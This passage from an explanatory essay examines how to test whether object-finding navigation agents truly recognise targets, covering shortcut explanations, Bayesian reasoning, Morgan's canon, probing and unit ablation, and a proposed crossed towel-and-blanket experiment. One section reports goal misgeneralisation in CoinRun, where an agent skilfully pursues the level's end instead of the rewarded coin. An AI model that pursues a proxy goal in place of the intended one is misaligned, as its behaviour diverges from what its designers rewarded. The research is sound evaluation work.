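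*STAGE* (2026), which also studies manipulation, separates finding the object from acting on it. Some of its instructions identify the target only by position, for example as the object to the right of a black bowl. Given these instructions, a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, located the target in 95.8% of the images. But OpenVLA scored only 7.7% on the study's measure of whether the robot's action responds to the target. The image and instruction contained enough information to identify the target, but that information had little influence on what the robot did.

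These arms had trained on particular scenes with one or a few tasks in each, which probably made them rely more on habit than an agent that searches many houses. They also start with the objects in view. Their results suggest what to test in navigation but do not show how often a navigation agent ignores the object's name.

*CAST* (2025) tries to correct the problem in training by adding instructions to existing robot data, so that each scene is paired with more than one instruction. The researchers tested the model on 27 real navigation tasks. Some required the robot to get within 50 cm of a named object, which makes it much harder to succeed by just reaching the right part of a room.

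### Stopping at the wrong thing

An agent can reveal a failure of recognition in an ordinary search by declaring success when the target is not there. Singh, Salvador and colleagues (2022) measured this in RoboTHOR in *A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents*. In 45% of its episodes, an agent trained by reward alone chose to stop when the target was not visible within 1 m.

A second agent got extra training in matching its memory to a diagram of the objects it had seen and their arrangement. It ended only 14.9% of episodes incorrectly. Singh and colleagues conjecture that the extra training kept it from mistaking other things for the target.

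A higher threshold for stopping could also explain much of the change. The rate of incorrect stops fell by 30 points, but the success rate rose by only about 12. The other 18 points must be episodes in which the agent ran out of time without stopping. An agent that needed stronger evidence before stopping would produce this pattern even if it recognised objects no better than before.

Some separate evidence suggests that the second agent's perception improved. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from each agent's memory which objects were in view, and the classifiers were more accurate for the second agent on almost every kind of object. But an agent may have this information in memory without using it to decide when to stop. In another experiment, an agent trained to predict directly which objects were visible succeeded in 54.8% of episodes in new computer-generated houses,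 compared with 62.4% for the agent trained by reward alone.

The 45% figure also mixes several kinds of error, since the agent may have stopped at the wrong object, at nothing in particular, or too far from the right one. Run-by-run descriptions help to distinguish these. *Embodied Agents Take Control* attributes 5 of 18 failures to the decision to stop, and in all five the agent had at least 380 actions left. Another failure involved both an unfinished search and a mistaken identification. The agent left an area with twin beds half searched, mistook a closed door for the bathroom and stopped at the nearest point to it.

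### Asking the agent to point

A more direct way to check what an agent has found is to make it point to the object. *REVERIE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gave agents instructions such as to fetch the lower picture beside the top of the stairs on a particular floor. The agent has to go there and select the picture's outline in the image, with only one guess per episode. A typical target viewpoint has about seven objects to choose from, so reaching the right place is not enough to succeed.

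| Who searches | Stops within 3 m | Selects the right object |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, familiar buildings | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Best agent, new buildings | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| System led to the goal, new buildings | 100% | 49.0% |
| People, new buildings | 81.5% | 77.8% |

The best agent lost more than two-fifths of its successes in new buildings when it also had to identify the object, while people lost fewer than one in twenty. Even when the researchers led the system to the right place, it chose the wrong object about half the time. People who started at the goal were right 90.8% of the time, so most instructions were clear enough.

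A correct choice of object does not show why the agent stopped, because a separate network, the pointer, makes that choice. In the best agent, the navigator receives the pointer's three best matches in each direction, so these matches can influence the route. In the simpler agents, the pointer runs only after the navigator has stopped.

Qi and colleagues also tested a navigator that received the instruction but no images. In one set of new buildings, it stopped within 3 m of the target in 9.4% of episodes, almost as often as the same navigator with images (10.1%), though it walked about 50% farther. The system still passed the pointing test by selecting the right object in 5.0% of episodes, presumably because the pointer received images even though the navigator did not.

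## What behaviour can establish about perception

A transfer result is evidence for recognition only to the extent that the other explanations predict a different result. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that an agent recognises the object, $S$ a rival hypothesis, such as that it infers the room from the object's name, and $E$ the result of the test. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid S)}.$$

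The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the result should change anyone's mind. In the 2019 test, an agent trained with room names did about as well on object-only goals as one trained without them. Suppose this result has probability 0.9 if the agent recognises objects and 0.8 if it infers rooms. Someone who started with even odds should then move only from 50% to 53% confidence that the agent recognises objects.

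The same result could be strong evidence of recognition when the rival explanation is an agent that is lost without the room word. If such an agent had only a 0.1 probability of doing so well, the result would raise even odds to 90% confidence in recognition. The advisor's help makes 0.1 too low for the actual test, but how much a result supports recognition still depends on which rival it is compared with.

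### Successes and failures

The chance model shows why successes and failures differ as evidence. In that model, $q$ is the probability of reaching the right room and $c$ is the chance rate. An agent that always recognises the object succeeds with probability $q$, and one that never does succeeds with probability $qc$. The likelihood ratios for a single episode are therefore

$$\text{success: } \frac{q}{qc} = \frac{1}{c}, \qquad \text{failure: } \frac{1-q}{1-qc}.$$

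With $c = 0.4$, a success favours recognition by 2.5 to 1, however good the agent is at finding rooms. Smaller rooms lower this ratio. A failure is weaker evidence when the agent explores poorly. If the agent reaches the right room 30% of the time ($q = 0.3$), a failure favours the hypothesis that it never recognises anything by only 1.3 to 1, compared with 6.4 to 1 if it gets there 90% of the time. More episodes help only if someone has measured $q$ and $c$, since otherwise a low success rate could just mean that the agent seldom finds the room.

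The model accounts only for luck. Successes can also come from a shortcut that nobody has thought of, and failures can come from unfamiliar wording. An agent trained on "find a towel in the bathroom" has never been given a goal that ends after "towel". An experimenter could check whether this matters by rewording the goal without removing anything, as in "in the bathroom, find a towel". If that alone halved the agent's success rate, a poor score on "find a towel" would be weak evidence that the agent doesn't recognise towels.

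Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, discusses failures of this kind using a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. For example, babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats, so they apparently expect it to fall. They still drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but this may be only because they have poor control of their hands.

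Allowing for such limits can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught one chimpanzee sign language, but he never mastered its syntax, which made it more likely that chimpanzees really lack linguistic ability.

In a navigation test, the experimenter can make similar allowances by starting the agent in the same room as the towel, using wording from training, giving the agent plenty of time, and checking by hand any stop that the evaluator rejects. If the agent still walks past the towel, that is much better evidence that the agent does not recognise it.

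Retraining the agent would not be a fair allowance, because the test is usually meant to establish what the agent has already learned. An agent that recognises towels after more training may not have recognised them before. Firestone mentions image classifiers that judged a cat with an elephant's skin to be an elephant, until researchers trained them on pictures in which texture did not indicate the object. He concludes that the networks could classify by shape but had not needed to. The retraining shows what a network of that design can learn, not what it had learned before.

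### Morgan's canon and its cost

Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result. They adapt this advice from Morgan's canon, a rule from the 1890s against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Their example is rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent skill disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story is a recollection passed on in conversation, not a published experiment, but the mistake is plausible.

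People find towels by looking for them, and may assume too readily that an agent which ends up beside a towel did the same. Morgan, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, explains this kind of mistake with an analogy. He imagines a chronometer that can reason and wants to know how other timepieces work, but can see only their hands. Because it runs on a mainspring, it assumes that every other clock does too. It never considers that a kitchen clock driven by falling weights may keep the same time.

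Morgan's canon is hard to apply to neural networks because it needs a scale from lower to higher processes. Morgan was thinking of evolution and development, which don't provide a ranking of the rules an agent might learn. For an agent that learns from scratch, inferring "bathroom" from "towel" may well be simpler than recognising a towel, since a bathroom fills the whole image and a towel only a corner of it. But an agent built on CLIP starts with an encoder that already relates pictures of towels to the word, so recognition could be the easier rule for it to learn. The canon is therefore a useful reminder to look for rival explanations, but it cannot replace an estimate of how likely each one is.

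Too strict a standard for recognition leads researchers to overlook real abilities. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine machine performance sceptically but rarely examine the human performance they compare it with. It discusses anthropofabulation, the bias of scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of what humans can do. People looking for a towel also go to the bathroom first, and might stop for a folded blanket seen from across the room. Anyone who calls an agent's similar errors a failure of recognition should give people the same test through the same camera.

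### Setting two cues against each other

Experiments on rats show a simple way to separate two rules that usually produce the same behaviour. A rat starts in the south arm of a plus-shaped maze and finds food in the east arm. It could learn a response, "turn right", or a place, "go to the east arm". Both rules lead to the food, so more runs from the same start cannot show which one the rat learned. The experimenter therefore starts the rat in the north arm, where a right turn leads to the west arm instead of the east arm. The experimenter also removes the food, because a rat could follow its smell east without having learned the place.

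The equivalent for an object-finding agent is to move the object to an unusual room, for example a towel from the bathroom to the study.

A test that puts two cues in conflict shows which one the agent mainly follows, but the other may still have some influence. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to get there. Colour clearly outweighed shape, but the agent might still have preferred the line if both objects had been yellow. Only a test with two yellow objects could show whether it had learned anything about the shape.

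### The coin that moved

The best-known experiment from the same study uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent mostly ignored it and went on to the end of the level as skilfully as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for.

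An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin, which serves as a baseline, like the chance rate in object-finding. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline predicted, so the coin may have influenced it slightly. In another study, *CoinRun* (2023), the usual agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. *CoinRun* suggests that the usual agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, 59% might have looked like fairly good evidence that the agent was seeking the coin.

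Since the coin had always been beside the end wall, the agent could have learned to move right or to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept moving right all 114 times. However, the critic, a part of the agent that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimate at the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to that estimate.

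Behaviour does not cleanly separate what an agent pursues, which is the main doubt in CoinRun, from what it perceives, which is the main doubt in object-finding. An agent that runs past a coin may register the coin but have learned nothing that makes it stop, or it may not register a coin in the middle of a level at all. Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position. Either explanation would fit the critic's value estimates being unaffected by the coin.

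In object-finding tasks, the experimenter can change the goal word, for example from "towel" to "sink" in a bathroom, while keeping everything in view the same. CoinRun doesn't allow this test because its agent takes no instructions.

A failed run can also be evidence of ability. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable a path would be for an agent heading towards some goal and for a system following arbitrary rules of movement. They calculated a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path on which the system got stuck. Both runs missed the goal, so a success rate would have counted them as equal. The researchers concede that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments.

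In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level could then find them anywhere. Placing a few towels in unusual rooms during training might similarly help an object-finding agent, though a house has more regularities to break than a CoinRun level.

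### Inferring abilities from patterns of success

Researchers can give an agent many tasks with different demands, rather than one decisive test, and ask which abilities would explain its pattern of successes. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to 68 entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in a 3D arena, in tasks modelled on animal experiments. The study used 69 tasks that differed in the reward's size, distance and position relative to the agent.

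Leaving out a term for random noise and one for a preference for left or right, their model is roughly

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(N - d)\times\sigma(V - s),$$

where $N$ is the agent's navigation ability, $d$ is how demanding the reward's distance and position are, $V$ is its visual ability, and $s$ is higher for smaller rewards. The function $\sigma$ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. The two parts multiply because good navigation is of no use to an agent that cannot see the reward. The chance model multiplies reaching the room by recognising the object for the same reason.

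The method estimates both abilities for each agent separately, without tasks devoted to either. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, it predicted the results of new tasks better than their overall success rate did. But the estimates are imprecise. One agent that solved 54% of the tasks had an estimated navigation ability of 2.5 on a scale up to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

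Nobody knew the true abilities of those agents, so the researchers also tried the method on 30 simulated ones. The tasks tested object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. One team invented the agents and generated their results, and a second team, which did not know how the agents worked, tried to describe them. The second team's descriptions were right in about 75% of cases. The method was good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise able agent, such as trouble with ramps or lava.

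It failed on agents that the first team called fraudsters, which only appeared to have object permanence. One rule these agents followed was to go where the reward had last been visible. An agent that goes to the bathroom when it hears "towel", without recognising towels, is a fraudster in this sense. Its results will look like those of an agent that does recognise towels unless some tasks distinguish the two agents and the model includes a feature that marks those tasks.

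Missing features also caused errors in assessing a more capable agent, which had object permanence only in tasks with cups. The model did not record whether a task used cups, so the method attributed the agent's failures in other tasks to a lack of object permanence and difficulty with platforms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 over all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the model.

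To use this approach for object-finding, researchers would record the distance, the chance rate and how usual the room is for the object in each episode. They could then estimate exploration and recognition together. The approach also partly answers Firestone's objection that differences between animals and machines in the Animal-AI tests are hard to interpret without considering what limits each one's performance. But ordinary test houses contain few towels in unusual rooms, so researchers would still have to create the most informative episodes deliberately.

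### Looking inside the agent

Morgan later imagines his chronometer taking the other clocks apart, as physiologists do with animals. Researchers can examine a neural network much more thoroughly, because they can record every unit at every step. They usually use a probe, like those that predicted camera positions from the encodings of scene-goal agents.

In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) studied two agents that searched for objects in single simulated rooms. They moved each agent along routes that a person had steered and recorded the 512 units of its memory. From these recordings, they used probes to predict whether the target was visible, how much of the image it filled, and its distance and direction. They did not probe for the kind of object in view, so target visibility is the closest measure to recognition.

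One of the two agents succeeded in 46% of episodes and the other in 12%. Probes predicted all these facts about the target better from the stronger agent than from the weaker one or from copies of either that had not been trained on the task. The stronger agent and its untrained copy used the same pretrained image network, so the difference between those two must come from what the agent's memory had learned to keep.

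That does not yet establish recognition. A bowl is often in view when a kitchen counter is, so bowls could be predicted fairly well from a memory that recorded only counters. The probes were tested in new rooms, but those rooms presumably had bowls on counters too. Moving the bowl would be as useful for testing a probe as for testing an agent.

Even information about the object itself might not affect what the agent does, because a probe can learn to pick out a pattern that the agent doesn't use. The same study also probed agents that navigate to coordinates. The probes could use the agents' memory to predict well which nearby positions were free of obstacles, even with networks that had never trained on the task. But when Dwivedi and colleagues disabled the 50 units most relevant to this prediction in one trained agent, its performance hardly changed. Either the agent did not use the information,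 or it had the same information in other units.

Disabling units is therefore more informative than probing alone. In the stronger object-finding agent, the researchers chose the units that best predicted whether the target was visible and disabled them by holding each at its average value. Disabling only 10 of these units lowered SPL much more than disabling 50 randomly chosen units, and the success rate began to fall as they disabled more. The agent evidently relied on those units. But many randomly chosen units may do very little in any agent, so they are a weak comparison, and the important units could have been tracking the target's usual surroundings rather than the target itself.

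Disabling units would be more informative if combined with an object swap. The experimenter would measure how much more often the agent stops for a towel than for a blanket in the same place, then disable the units and measure again. If the agent still stopped but no longer distinguished between the two, the units probably carried the information that separates towels from blankets. If it stopped less often for both, the units may have a more general role in stopping.

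### Systems with a separate detector

Many recent systems divide the work between components. In *EvolveNav*, a pretrained vision model identifies the target and a language model decides where to search. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) describes a search that ends when the system accepts a candidate as its target and stops, or when it runs out of steps. Accepting the wrong object and running out of steps both count as failures, but the record shows which one happened.

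If a navigation system has a separate vision model, researchers can test that model on photographs to see whether it recognises a sofa, rather than inferring this from the system's route. The remaining questions are whether the vision model depends on context and whether the system stops because of the model's output.

Vision models sometimes depend on context. Geirhos and colleagues cite image classifiers that failed to recognise cows on a beach, and one that described empty green hills as a herd of grazing sheep. A detector might similarly report a towel whenever it sees a rail. Some detectors instead learn what an object looks like too coarsely, and Chai and colleagues say that such systems are repeatedly misled by objects that resemble the target.

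Knowledge about rooms enters these systems openly. After each search, *EvolveNav* extracts rules for future searches and rates the steps that led to them by a score of the form

$$S = \alpha\, S_{\text{room}} + (1-\alpha)\, S_{\text{object}},$$

where the two parts measure how well the type of room and the objects in view fit the target. A step into a bathroom can therefore earn credit in a search for a towel before any towel is in view. This is not a shortcut in itself, because the vision model still has to identify the target.

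The division is less clear when one vision-language model processes the images and chooses every action. Such a model may generate the statement that it sees a towel on the rail, which researchers can check against the image. But it might have generated the same statement in any bathroom, and its next action may not depend on that statement. Replacing the towel is therefore as necessary for testing these models as it was for the agents of 2019.

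### A test that crosses room and object

In a simulator with editable houses, the following design would separate recognition, room inference and luck. Each house contains one towel, in either the bathroom or the study. In half of the episodes, the experimenter replaces the towel with a folded blanket of similar size and colour. The agent starts in the same room as the object and can bring it into view with one turn. It receives the instruction "find a towel" and has no advisor. The experimenter records whether the agent stops within the success radius of the object before leaving the room or running out of time.

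Suppose the chance rate in each room is 40%. The table gives plausible rates of stopping within the radius for four kinds of agent. The 80% allows for some missed towels, and the 10% for some blankets mistaken for towels.

| How the agent decides to stop | Bathroom, towel | Bathroom, blanket | Study, towel | Study, blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises towels | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Infers the room from the word | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
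| Stops by luck in any room | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Recognises towels only in their usual surroundings | 80% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

An ordinary benchmark mostly includes the first condition, a towel in a bathroom. An agent that recognises towels is only twice as likely to stop there as one that infers the room. When the towel is in the study, the agent that recognises towels is 16 times as likely to stop beside it as the one that infers the room, but still only twice as likely as an agent that stops by luck, so the test also needs the blanket.

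The last row is a reason to cross the two changes instead of testing each separately. Someone who replaced the towel only in bathrooms would conclude, partly correctly, that this agent recognises towels, while someone who only moved the towel to the study would conclude, also partly correctly, that it infers the room.

#### How many episodes it needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

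$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent episodes.

| What the experimenter wants to detect | Rates compared | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Clear recognition: towel against blanket | 80% and 10% | 4 |
| Room inference: bathroom against study | 40% and 5% | 19 |
| Partial recognition: towel against blanket | 60% and 40% | 95 |
| Slight recognition: towel against blanket | 50% and 40% | 385 |

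The formula is unreliable for samples as small as four. About 20 episodes per condition, or 80 in all, should be enough to tell the clear patterns apart. Detecting an agent that recognises towels only some of the time takes about 100 per condition, or 400 in all. Detecting slight recognition would take more than 1,500, and might not be worth the effort.

These numbers assume independent episodes, which is optimistic if many come from the same house. Yang and colleagues dealt with this problem in their tests of single decisions by using statistical models that allow for similarities within a building and within a route. As a rough guide, if each house supplies $m$ episodes with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of episodes increases by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten episodes per house in each condition and a correlation of 0.1, the 100 episodes become 190, spread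 over 19 houses. Using the same houses and starting positions in all four conditions should offset some of this increase, because a difficult house will be difficult in every condition. Repeating an episode adds no information if the agent always makes the same choices.

#### What could still go wrong

An agent that fails to stop at the towel in the study may perform poorly in that kind of room whatever the target. To check, the experimenter can ask it to find something that belongs there, such as a desk. If it stops at the desk but not at the towel, it has a specific problem with towels outside bathrooms. As in any swap test, the episodes should also include several kinds of distractor and towels of several colours.

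A further test reuses the same scenes with the goal "find a blanket". This doubles the number of episodes, and the agent must have seen the word "blanket" in training. An agent that uses the word to decide which object to stop for should now pass the towel and stop at the blanket. An agent that learned to stop at towels whatever the instruction would fail this test, even though it would have shown the pattern expected of recognition in the first four conditions.
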